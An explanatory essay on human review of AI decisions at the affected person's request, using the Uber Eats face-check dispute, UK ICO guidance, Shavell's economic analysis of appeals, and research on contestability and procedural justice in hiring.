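# Human review of AI decisions at the request of the person affected

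## What it means for an affected person to trigger human review

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a shift of work. In human review, a person with authority to change such a decision looks at the individual case. Often the organisation chooses which cases get reviewed, but sometimes the person affected can trigger a review. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom give people that power over some decisions. How far the power should extend depends on what it lets people do, and one courier's dispute with a delivery platform illustrates most of the distinctions.

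### A courier and a face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app, which used Microsoft's facial-recognition software, asked him for selfies more and more often to confirm his identity. In 2021 Uber told him it was removing his account because of "continued mismatches", according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Manjang had suggested that a human look at the photos. Uber answered that after "careful consideration" it was deactivating the account, according to The Guardian's *Uber Eats treats drivers as ‘numbers not humans’, says dismissed UK courier* (2022). He sued for discrimination. Uber reinstated him and later settled.

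Uber gave a different account in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, saying that Manjang lost access only temporarily, after a human check of his face and a separate flag for unusual use. The settlement did not resolve that disagreement. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software alone suspended other Uber drivers, though Uber has appealed.

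Manjang is the **affected party**, the person the decision is about. An affected party does not have to use the system; a job applicant, for example, may never use the software that ranks applications. Uber is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions or serve people. A **review trigger** is the rule or event that sends a case to a human.

The type of request depends on when the affected person asks for a human. In an **opt-out**, the person chooses a human before the AI system is used. Uber would have offered one if it had let couriers choose, before taking any selfie, to have staff check their identity instead. In an **escalation request**, the person asks to be transferred to a human during an exchange with an AI system. In an **appeal**, the person asks a human to reconsider a decision that has already been made. Whatever its wording, Manjang's suggestion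 about the photos was an escalation request if the checks were still running when he made it, and an appeal if Uber had already decided.

A request for human review also doesn't guarantee a **hand-off**, the actual transfer of the conversation or case to a human. It may produce only another automated reply. Manjang received a message that mentioned careful consideration, but could not tell from it who, if anyone, had considered the case.

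### Four ways a case reaches a person

| Review trigger | What selects the case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review | Membership of a category, such as all permanent deactivations | The lawmaker or deployer who draws the category |
| Random audit | A random draw, which uses nothing about the case | Whoever sets the sampling rate |
| Low model confidence | The model's uncertainty, estimated from the data it has | The deployer, who sets the threshold |
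| Request | What the affected party knows, and how much the result matters to them | The affected party |

Mandatory review covers everyone in its category, but it uses the staff time that the deployer automated to save. Random audit takes far less time but reaches few people. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 drivers' accounts a month, 500 of them wrongly, and auditors check a random 2% of the suspensions. They will read 200 files and find about ten mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 2 to 8%, but it leaves about 490 drivers wrongly suspended. An audit therefore mainly helps the deployer learn about the system. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) makes the converse point that individual challenges may correct single decisions without exposing a bias that runs through all of them.

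Machine-learning researchers have studied low confidence more closely than any other trigger, under the name "learning to defer". *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses the term for a system that either makes an automated prediction or delegates the decision to a human expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that designers include the expert's own decisions in the loss that the algorithm minimises, so that a case goes to a human when the human is likely to do better by enough to justify the expense.

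In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, experts have limited time, so the decision to defer a case depends partly on the state of the system. A doubtful case that would reach a human on a quiet day may not on a busy one. The system also gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, so it can't learn from a confident mistake, which nobody reviews or corrects. If a face matcher is confidently wrong about a courier every time, this trigger will never send his case to a human.

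An affected person can request review whether or not the model's output is uncertain, and the request can bring in facts that the deployer never had. The request also reflects the person's own interests. A **strategic request** is one made because review may yield a better outcome, whether or not the person thinks the decision was correct. Two measures of a request channel's performance are **uptake**, the share of entitled people who use it, and the **reversal rate**, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes in full or in part.

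A deployer can use several triggers at once, but only the request lets affected people choose which cases are reviewed. A deployer that uses only the other three, however often, has not given affected people the power to trigger review.

### Before the decision and after it

In draft guidance revised in March 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

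Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) requires a person to take part before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change. That person must have the authority to change it, be trained in how the system works and where it fails, and consider the data behind the decision. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews an automated lateness record and then decides to issue a warning. By contrast, the ICO considers that meaningful human involvement is missing when a bank's software sets credit-card offers in real time and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

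A bank's customer can ask for human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes this as a case-by-case review of a significant, solely automated decision, with a real possibility of changing it. The reviewer must see the data the system used and any new evidence the person sends in.

Random audit does not count as human involvement, because some decisions go unchecked, or as human intervention, because the affected person does not trigger it. Sending only low-confidence cases to a human seems to fail for the same reasons, since no human is involved in the cases the model handles confidently and nobody outside the organisation has requested a review.

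The two ideas also exclude each other in law. If a human was meaningfully involved, the decision was not solely automated, and the right to intervention under these provisions does not arise. This gives Uber's claim about a human face check some weight. These rules would not entitle a courier today to review by a second person if the same check met the ICO's tests, but they could if someone had merely clicked through the mismatches.

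The driver loses no working days if review happens before a suspension. If it happens only after the driver requests intervention, the ICO's draft allows the organisation up to a month to act, and two more months for a complex case. The driver may earn nothing through the app during that time.

### Contesting a decision and changing one's situation

Researchers distinguish contestation, in which a person says that a decision was wrong, from recourse, in which the person accepts the decision and asks what to do differently next time. For example, a rejected applicant seeking recourse might learn that one more internship would have earned an interview, and then look for one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and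 counts a demand for review or for a rerun as part of this.

Recourse and contestation require different information. Much of the research uses counterfactual explanations, which state how the output would change if some input were different. A person seeking recourse needs to know which inputs they can alter, while a person contesting a decision often needs to know whether it depended on inputs that should not have counted, such as race or age, which they cannot alter. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year is the "minimal" change, so software that reports only minimal changes would just advise him to work another year. Recourse also presumes that the applicant trusts the decision and cooperates, whereas contestation is adversarial, and the deployer may prefer that nobody find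 the mistake.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two senses of "wrong" in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. To apply their scheme to a platform that wants to suspend drivers who share their accounts, let *y* = 1 if a driver really does share, *x* be the true facts the platform considers, and *p(x)* be the true probability of sharing given those facts. The platform suspends a driver when the probability exceeds a threshold τ.

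- The *normatively correct* decision matches *y*: suspend the sharers and nobody else.
- The *epistemically correct* decision suspends when *p(x)* > τ.
- The *actual* decision suspends when *p̂(x̃)* > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data on file, either of which may be off.

Suppose the threshold for suspension, τ, is 0.9, and a driver's true facts give a 0.95 probability of guilt. Five of every hundred drivers with that profile are innocent. If this driver is one of them, the suspension is epistemically correct because 0.95 exceeds τ, but the judgment that he is guilty is wrong.

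Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a decision maker's own standards, should lead it to reverse a decision. Incorrect data, such as another person's photo on the profile, shows an epistemic error. So does what they call predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Neglected evidence that overrules the prediction shows the normative error. The innocent driver at 0.95 would need this third kind, such as proof that he made the deliveries himself.

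His case also complicates the term **unfounded request**, which matters to deployers and means a request to review a decision that was correct under the rules. Because he is innocent, his request is well founded if the platform's rule forbids sharing an account. But if the rule permits suspension above a stated level of risk, his request is unfounded despite his innocence.

### Starting a review and changing the result

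Huang and Grote set two standards for how much a person must show. Under the **triggering standard**, evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review. Changing the decision requires meeting the **overturn standard**, which is more demanding.

A right to force review concerns only the triggering standard. Once a driver meets it, the deployer must have a person review the case, but the right doesn't let the driver decide the outcome. The reviewer may look at the selfies, conclude that they show someone else, and leave the suspension in place without violating the driver's right. If the right also covered the overturn standard, drivers would decide their own cases, and everyone who asked would get their account back. People who object that a right to review lets people overrule the system usually confuse the two standards.

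The standard for getting a review can differ from the standard for reversing a decision. A deployer might review every case on request but reverse only on clear proof. The ICO draft comes close to review on request, since it describes a right to ask for human review without requiring evidence. Huang and Grote's version requires more of the affected person, and whether people can meet that requirement depends on what the deployer tells them. Houston's school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and, in some cases, to dismiss them. The private company behind the system kept its source code and methods secret. Lyons and colleagues recount how twelve teachers and their union had to go to court, where they won on the ground that they could not meaningfully challenge the results.

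Openness about the model does not fully solve this. A model might still reject a candidate if only their race were changed to white, or only their gender to male, but accept them if both were changed. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of features as well as single ones. With *k* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*k* − 1 changes to try, or 31 for five features. Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model.

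Evidence too weak to overturn a decision can also have some use, because triggering a review requires less evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanation methods can reveal at most that the model errs somewhere near a person's case, and they conclude that this is too little to overturn the decision. It may still be a decent reason for a human to review the decision.

### Three hard cases

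*A third party suffers from a decision about someone else.* Suppose the face check wrongly passes an impostor, who then robs a customer. The decision was about the account holder, so the customer is not an affected party in the sense used here and cannot appeal. The account holder, if he rented out the login, does not want to. Requests will hardly ever reveal mistaken approvals, so a deployer worried about them needs audits or mandatory review. Alternatively, more people could be allowed to request review. Under Australian administrative law, a person must have "standing" to seek review, for instance by being affected by the decision, and Lyons and colleagues leave open where that line should fall for an algorithmic system. They quote the legal scholar Marco Almada, who would let "users and third parties" seek human intervention. The case is simpler when a third party speaks *for* affected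 people, because the grievance is still theirs. For example, a French human rights association brought the complaint behind the Uber fine on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator.

*The affected party never learns of the decision.* In the ICO's bank example, a customer whom the software passes over for a higher credit limit may hear nothing. As an affected party she may have the right to ask for review, but she doesn't know there is a decision to review. Britain's equality watchdog raised a similar concern about Manjang, who it said did not know that his account was being deactivated. The ICO draft requires organisations to tell people about each such decision and how to challenge it. Without that notice, people cannot use the right. Anyone calculating uptake should include people who were never told in the denominator, because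 otherwise a deployer could raise the rate by telling fewer people.

*An AI agent asks on the person's behalf.* If the affected party told the agent to ask, the request is theirs, just as if a union official had written the letter for them. Huang and Grote already allow for expert help in reading and scrutinising a decision. An agent without that authority is a third party, and a deployer may reasonably want proof of the instruction, though each proof it demands raises the triggering standard slightly. The case is harder when a person tells an agent to appeal everything that goes against them, because the agent might file before they have read the decision. The appeal still counts as a request from the affected party, but it is no longer a sign that they think anything went wrong. The review must come from a human on the deployer's side; if a second AI system answers the agent, no hand-off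 has taken place.

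## The argument that affected people know where the errors are

Of the four review triggers, only the request draws on what the affected person knows. Economists of law have used this fact to argue for letting affected people trigger review. People tend to know when a decision has wronged them, so a system that waits for them to object will direct its reviewers to the mistakes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed this argument for courts in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). In *How AI can learn from the law* (2023), Cohen, Babic and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which an appeals process brings in human experts. They point out that algorithms now make very large numbers of decisions, while much of the public is reluctant to give up expert human judgment.

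### Why the losing side picks the cases

A state that wants fewer wrong verdicts could pay for better trial judges and longer hearings. It could also let a higher court choose which verdicts to review. Shavell asked why legal systems leave that choice to the disappointed litigant, and his answer has three steps.

1. Litigants have information about whether the trial court made a mistake, which the higher court lacks until somebody appeals.
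2. The higher court reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones. An appeal is therefore worth more to a litigant whom the trial court wronged, and wronged litigants appeal more often.
3. Review then falls mainly on cases that contain errors, which can make it cheaper than taking more care over every trial.

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003) illustrates the second step with a numerical example. A reversal would bring the litigant $100,000, and the higher court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of right ones. An appeal is therefore worth $80,000 on average after a wrong decision and $30,000 after a right one. If an appeal costs $50,000, only the victims of wrong decisions will bring one, a result Shavell calls separation.

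For victims of mistakes to appeal while other losers don't, the cost of an appeal must fall between those two values. Where it doesn't, the state can change the cost. If an appeal costs $10,000, everyone who loses will appeal, but a $40,000 fee would deter those whose cases were decided correctly. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal, but a $50,000 subsidy would lead the victims of mistakes to do so.

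On this account, an appeals process is worth having if an error does more harm than the cost of an appeal plus the expected harm from errors that the higher court misses. If an error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs society $150,000, and the higher court misses 20% of errors, then each error costs an average of $250,000 with appeals and $500,000 without them.

Since a mistake at trial now does less damage, Shavell concludes that the state should spend less on preventing it. By the same reasoning, a deployer could run a cheaper and less accurate model if people can appeal. But in the basic model every victim of an error appeals, and a deployer can't count on that.

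### A hundred thousand refusals

The argument can work even if some wrongly refused people don't appeal and some rightly refused people do. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications, 10% of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do 5% of the rightly refused. Each review costs 30 euros, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, both when the software was right and when it was wrong.

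The 10,000 wrongly refused applicants file 5,000 appeals, and the 90,000 rightly refused file 4,500. The reviewer corrects 4,500 of the wrong refusals but also overturns 450 of the right ones. The lender therefore makes 4,050 fewer errors, at a cost of about 70 euros per error removed. An auditor who reviews the same number of refusals chosen at random removes far fewer errors.

| | Appeals | Random audit |
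|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Cost | 285,000 euros | 285,000 euros |
| Wrong refusals among them | 5,000 | 950 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 4,500 | 855 |
| Right refusals overturned | 450 | 855 |
| Net reduction in errors | 4,050 | 0 |

Reviewing all 100,000 refusals would cost 3 million euros and wouldn't reduce the number of errors, because the reviewer would correct 9,000 wrong refusals but also overturn 9,000 correct ones.

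A general rule lies behind these figures. Let *q* be the share of reviewed cases in which the decision was wrong, and *r* the reviewer's accuracy. A review removes an error with probability *qr* and creates one with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). The net gain per case is

*qr* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) = *q* + *r* − 1.

Review therefore reduces errors only if *q* is larger than 1 − *r*, the reviewer's own error rate. In the audit both are 10%, so reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, on average. Among the appeals *q* is about 53%, so each review removes about 0.43 errors on average.

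The rule assumes that wrong refusals and wrong approvals do equal harm, which is often false. If a wrong approval does *k* times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the net gain from appeals is 4,500 − 450*k*, which stays positive until *k* reaches ten. The net gain from the audit is 855 − 855*k*, which is negative whenever wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals. In a benefits office, where a wrong refusal can cause someone to lose their home, *k* may be below one, so even random review may be worthwhile.

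The rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at spotting both kinds of mistake. The court in Shavell's example is not, since it overturns 30% of the correct decisions it reviews. It would do more harm than good if fewer than about 27% of the appeals it heard were well founded.

More accurate software makes review harder to justify. Suppose the lender improves its model until only 1% of the 100,000 refusals are wrong, and people appeal at the same rates as before. Then 500 wrongly refused applicants and 4,950 rightly refused ones appeal. A reviewer who is still right 90% of the time corrects 450 wrong refusals but wrongly overturns 495 right ones, so review now adds more errors than it removes.

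One remedy is to limit what the reviewer may change. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compares two rules in a setting where one AI model reviews another's proposals. Under the broad rule, any readable recommendation from the reviewer replaces the original proposal. Under the stricter rule, a recommendation replaces the proposal only if a mechanical check against the task data supports it. The stricter rule reduces both the number of cases the reviewer can correct and the number it can make worse.

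An overturn standard does the same for a human reviewer. Suppose the lender's staff may reverse a refusal only on documentary proof, and that they then correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see and overturn 1% of the right ones. With the improved model, they would remove about 250 errors on balance instead of adding 45. With the original model, they would remove 2,955, compared with 4,050 under the looser standard. A deployer whose software improves therefore has reason to raise the overturn standard, even if it leaves the triggering standard unchanged. The whole calculation depends on how accurate human reviewers are, which is an empirical question.

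### What a refused person can know

Reviews can correct more errors than they introduce even if the lender's customers aren't sure which refusals were wrong. Wrongly refused customers only have to appeal at a higher rate than correctly refused ones, and how much higher depends on the software and the reviewer. If 10% of refusals are wrong and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, any higher rate is enough. If the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, the rate must be more than 2.25 times as high. With the improved model and the reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it must be more than eleven times as high.

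Whether affected people know where the errors are depends partly on the kind of decision. A student accused of cheating by her school knows whether she cheated, and a courier knows whether he lent out his account. A loan applicant knows her income and intentions, but the bank is predicting repayment, and she can't know whether she will lose her job next year. She may also know little about her own file. Freiesleben and colleagues mention files containing public records that belong to someone else with the same name, an error the applicant usually can't see. But Huang and Grote observe that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. If the error comes from a fact about the applicant's life, she may be the only person who can point it out.

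Common explanations of a model's output do not supply what she lacks, because they reveal at most an error somewhere near her case. Freiesleben and colleagues proved this in May 2026 for counterfactual explanations and two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs near her case to show which way each input pushes the result. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the output the same for nearly all similar cases. Each of the three methods can reveal a conflict with common sense about lending, but even if common sense is right in her case, the conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near it.

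One of their counterexamples, put in terms of loans, shows why. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender should approve everyone at 0.5 or above. A faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation shows her that somebody almost identical to her, just above 0.25, would have got the loan. Her own refusal was correct, so the mistake she has found is the other person's approval.

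They also trained a decision tree on a standard set of German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the applicant would have good reason to distrust the tree, but that doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

The accuracy figures that Freiesleben and colleagues give for the tree imply that about 37 of its 70 refusals in the test data were mistakes. Knowing this error rate would have given a refused applicant a better reason to appeal than any of the three explanations could. By the *q* + *r* − 1 rule, the lender would also have gained from reviewing every refusal, provided that its reviewers were right more than about half the time.

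That figure describes refusals in general. For a single case, Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the deployer train many equally well-supported models and report how many reach each decision. If 30 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random from the group therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. Huang and Grote likewise consider information about a model's uncertainty useful to someone contesting a decision, even though it does not explain how the model works.

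*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that affected people should be allowed to test the system. A lawyer can't cross-examine software as they could a human official. But software produces exact scores, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, so a person with access can find out precisely which changes would have altered the result. The deployer wouldn't have to reveal the model's internals, and in high-risk areas licensed representatives would run the tests on people's behalf.

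Disclosure of this kind also helps people mislead the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns how the screening software works. She might correct an error by removing signs of her gender that the software mistakenly counts against her, or cause one by lying about her experience. Similarly, in appeals, information that helps people who were wrongly refused to recognise a mistake also helps those who were rightly refused to invent a convincing one, so the difference between the two groups' appeal rates may shrink.

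### Schwartz's objections and Shavell's reply

Edward Schwartz, then at Harvard and Yale Law School, accepted that the question was important but found two flaws in the answer. In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), he objects that the judges in the model behave like automatons. If only the victims of error appeal, a judge who understands this can reverse every decision without reading the case. Litigants who rightly lost will then appeal too, since they are sure to win, and appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones.

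On the lender's figures, a reviewer who approved every appellant would at first do more good than harm, correcting 5,000 wrong refusals and overturning 4,500 correct ones. But applicants would hear of it, and if all 100,000 appealed, the reviewer would correct 10,000 wrong refusals and approve 90,000 people whom the lender should have turned down.

Shavell had anticipated this problem and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to infer from the fact of an appeal that the appellant is right. Schwartz answered that such a rule is not "subgame perfect", a game theory term for a plan that nobody would have reason to abandon when the time came to carry it out. A judge who already knows that the appellant is right has no reason to pretend otherwise. In his *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell pointed to legal practice, reporting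 that teachers of civil procedure he had asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for the judgment.

This is a fair answer for judges who have to publish their reasons, but a weaker one for a deployer's staff, who may never have to give any. A deployer could mix appeals with randomly chosen cases and not tell reviewers which are which, but reviewers would recognise an appeal as soon as they saw new evidence from the appellant, which the ICO's draft guidance requires them to look at.

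Schwartz also doubted that fees could separate the two groups, because the state can't tell in advance whose appeal is legitimate and so can't charge the others more. Shavell shows in reply that a single fee for everybody is enough, provided that it makes the total cost of appealing more than a correctly defeated litigant can expect to gain and less than a wronged one can.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that litigants can tell which group they are in. If an approval is worth 400 euros to each of the lender's applicants, an appeal is worth 360 euros to the wrongly refused and 40 to the rightly refused. If people consider only their expected gain, then at any cost between those amounts only the wrongly refused will appeal. If an appeal costs nothing, which AI-written appeals make more likely, all 100,000 will appeal. Then *q* falls back to 10%, and the lender pays 3 million euros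 for no net improvement. A fee of 50 euros would prevent this, but it would also shut out wrongly refused people who don't have 50 euros.

Schwartz's remaining objection is that Shavell's model leaves too little room for improving trials and so overstates what appeals add. The model lets litigants choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach the trial court as given. Schwartz argued that people also choose whether to sue, and that a state that discouraged weak suits might need fewer appeals. Shavell replied that even if every suit had merit, trial judges could still get the damages or the punishment wrong. The objection is stronger for some automated decisions than for others. A lender's applicants choose to apply, and clearer criteria might persuade those with no chance not to. Nobody chooses to be the subject of a face check, so Shavell's assumption holds there.

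Later figures suggest that appeals in real courts do a poor job of separating victims of error from other losing parties. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, says that the United States has hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters of them fail. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the original decision was right. But if only victims of error appealed, appeal courts would be missing about three errors in four, and it seems more likely that many appellants had no good case. Appellants also have little reason to hold back, since they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's.

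Shavell's remedy is a cheap first look, after which the court decides whether to hear the appeal in full. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a first look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. A case with a 25% chance of success isn't worth a full appeal, which would lose $37,500 on average. If the first look can sort such cases into those with a 10% chance and those with a 90% chance, and only the second group gets a full appeal, the average gain is about $3,400 per case. For cases with a 15% chance, even the first look costs more than it brings in. Shavell would let appellants choose between a first look and a direct full appeal, because they know the most about their initial chances. A deployer could do the same, but if software takes the first look, people whose appeals end there get no human review.

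### Whether the threat of appeal disciplines software

Appeals may also prevent mistakes. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell models an adjudicator who would prefer a decision other than the best one. Suppose the best award is 1,000 euros, the adjudicator would like to award 600, and an appeal costs each side 100. A litigant appeals if the appeal would gain them more than 100 euros, so any award below 900 or above 1,100 leads to an appeal, and the higher court then sets the award at 1,000. The adjudicator's best choice is therefore to award 900, which nobody appeals. The threat of an appeal has moved the award 300 euros closer to the best one.

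Random monitoring can also discipline adjudicators, but someone has to do it and pay for it. The threat of appeal costs less because the litigants already know how far the decision is from the correct one. In practice, adjudicators can't predict exactly who will appeal, so some appeals take place, and Shavell shows that the process may then cost more than it is worth.

Software has no preference about whether its outputs are reversed, but the deployer might, since it pays the reviewers and can change the model or the threshold when reversals accumulate. Shavell suggests that something like an appeal can control any agent if a third person can see what the agent does, can report it credibly to whoever the agent answers to, and has a motive to do so. A refused applicant certainly has the motive, but the work on explanations shows that she has difficulty seeing the error and proving it.

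The threat also depends on who hears the appeal. Shavell notes that the process is worthless if the reviewer has the same preferences as the first decision-maker, because the reviewer would not change the decision. A platform's own staff are close to this position when they review a suspension policy that the platform likes. They are more useful when the company did not want the result, such as when a face matcher locks out good couriers. To change decisions that suit the deployer, the appeal has to reach someone outside it, such as a regulator or a court.

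A deployer can also make appeals against itself more expensive, which Shavell's adjudicator can't. In the model, a decision can stray from the best one by as much as an appeal costs. A platform that hides the appeal form, or asks for the same documents three times, can therefore stray further and receives fewer complaints. With several levels of appeal, the costs add up. If internal review costs a driver 50 euros in time, a complaint to a regulator 100 and a court case 1,000, the platform's decision may stray by up to 1,150 euros. Shavell finds that in the basic model the state should subsidise the whole cost of appealing, because the adjudicator would then choose exactly the best decision. A small number of appeals can mean either that the decisions are good or that the appeal channel is bad.

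When only one party can appeal, as with someone claiming social security benefits, the threat of appeal also does nothing to discourage decisions that are too generous to that party. A deployer can avoid appeals by approving doubtful cases. A lender will limit this because it loses money on bad loans, but a platform that lets impostors through has less reason to, because its customers bear much of the harm.

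Some decision-makers may take less care because appeals exist. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model a judge who dislikes both doing harm and being reversed. Suppose the judge counts an uncorrected mistake as a loss of 10 and a reversal as a loss of 2, and the higher court reverses 80% of mistakes. Without appeals, each mistake is a loss of 10. With appeals, the average loss per mistake is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so the judge has less reason to try hard. A judge who cares more about reputation, and counts a reversal as a loss of 20, would have an average loss of 18 and try harder. In the full model the result also depends on how the accuracy of verdicts affects crime, and Chopard and colleagues conclude that appeals can raise or lower the number of errors.

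A deployer resembles the first judge if a reversal costs it 30 euros of staff time and little else. Suppose the lender saves money by using a model that wrongly refuses 12,000 people instead of 10,000, and half of them appeal as before. The reviewers will correct 5,400 refusals rather than 4,500, so the appeals channel will look busier and more successful. But the number of wrong refusals that stand will rise from 5,500 to 6,600, including 6,000 for which nobody requested a review.

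## The argument that people are owed a hearing by a person

Many defenders of human review think that someone who loses a job or a loan should be able to put their side to a person, even if the decision turns out to be right. They would keep appeals even if a very accurate model left almost no errors to correct, or if careless reviewers made decisions worse. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) expresses a common form of this view, describing the ability to contest important decisions as a way to uphold dignity and autonomy.

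The argument needs three premises:

- Listening to people about a decision that matters to them shows respect, and decision-makers owe them that respect.
- People accept decisions more readily, even unwelcome ones, if they can question them.
- Only a human being can give such a hearing.

No survey can settle the moral claim about respect, but psychologists have studied people's acceptance of decisions for about fifty years. The claim that the hearing must be by a person is usually the least defended. Without it, the argument still supports a right to be heard, but possibly by software.

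### What being heard does for people

Procedural-justice research examines how people judge the way a decision was made, apart from whether they like the result. In 1975 the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome and may get them a better one. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later offered another explanation, that people judge how much they count by how an authority treats them. On their account, an official who listens shows people that they count, even if they lose.

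Researchers can separate the two explanations by letting people speak without letting them affect the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) review such experiments in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. In 1990, Lind and two co-authors found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Similarly, people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment is too small to make the forecasts much better.

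Tyler's work also links fair treatment to obedience, since people who think an official has treated them fairly say they are more willing to defer. The evidence for this link is less secure, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have challenged it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Tyler to argue that an AI system can perform well and still meet resistance, because people also ask what right it has to decide. Social media let far more people speak and organise, yet many of them came to question why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri recommends a "credible second look", with impartial review and effective redress, but thinks appeals can provide only part of the legitimacy a system needs. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may make moderation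 less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

### Job seekers choose between hiring systems

Most earlier studies of people subject to automated decisions held the system's accuracy fixed. They couldn't tell whether people wanted an appeal for its own sake or as a remedy for mistakes, so Wang and colleagues varied both. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which of the two they would prefer to be evaluated by. Six features varied at random and independently of one another:

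- who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI had passed, or a human to whom the AI made suggestions
- the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants got a meaningful explanation
- whether they could have a human evaluate them from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human would look again after a rejection (an appeal)
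- whether the system had an independent audit for bias.

This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the average effect of each feature across all combinations of the others. Respondents chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, so an appeal raised the probability that a system was chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on probability of choice | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
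|---|---|---|
| Human involved, instead of AI alone | +0.272 | −0.046 |
| Appeal added | +0.156 | +0.001 |
| Opt-out added | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation added | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Bias audit added | +0.068 | +0.012 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | |

Putting a human into the decision mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The last column shows that the appeal's value hardly changed when the error rate rose from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval for the change, −0.020 to 0.022). Wang and colleagues decided before examining the data to treat any change within 0.05 as negligible, and the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all met that criterion. If applicants wanted an appeal only to undo mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate, where a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need it.

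At a 10% error rate, by contrast, a desire for error correction alone could explain the size of the appeal's effect, if respondents imagined a near-perfect reviewer. Each percentage point of error changed the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014, so removing every mistake at that rate should raise the probability by about 0.14. The appeal raised it by 0.150. But at a 30% error rate, the same reviewer should raise it by about 0.43, and the appeal still raised it by only about 0.15. This comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues caution that the effects aren't exchange rates.

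Human involvement failed the test because the value respondents placed on it did not rise with the error rate. That value was almost the same at wrongful rejection rates of 10% and 20% (0.285 and 0.289) but fell to 0.239 at 30%. The fall was not statistically significant in an alternative model, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Respondents also preferred, by 0.030, a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. Only the first can accept someone the AI would have rejected, but this preference did not grow with the error rate either.

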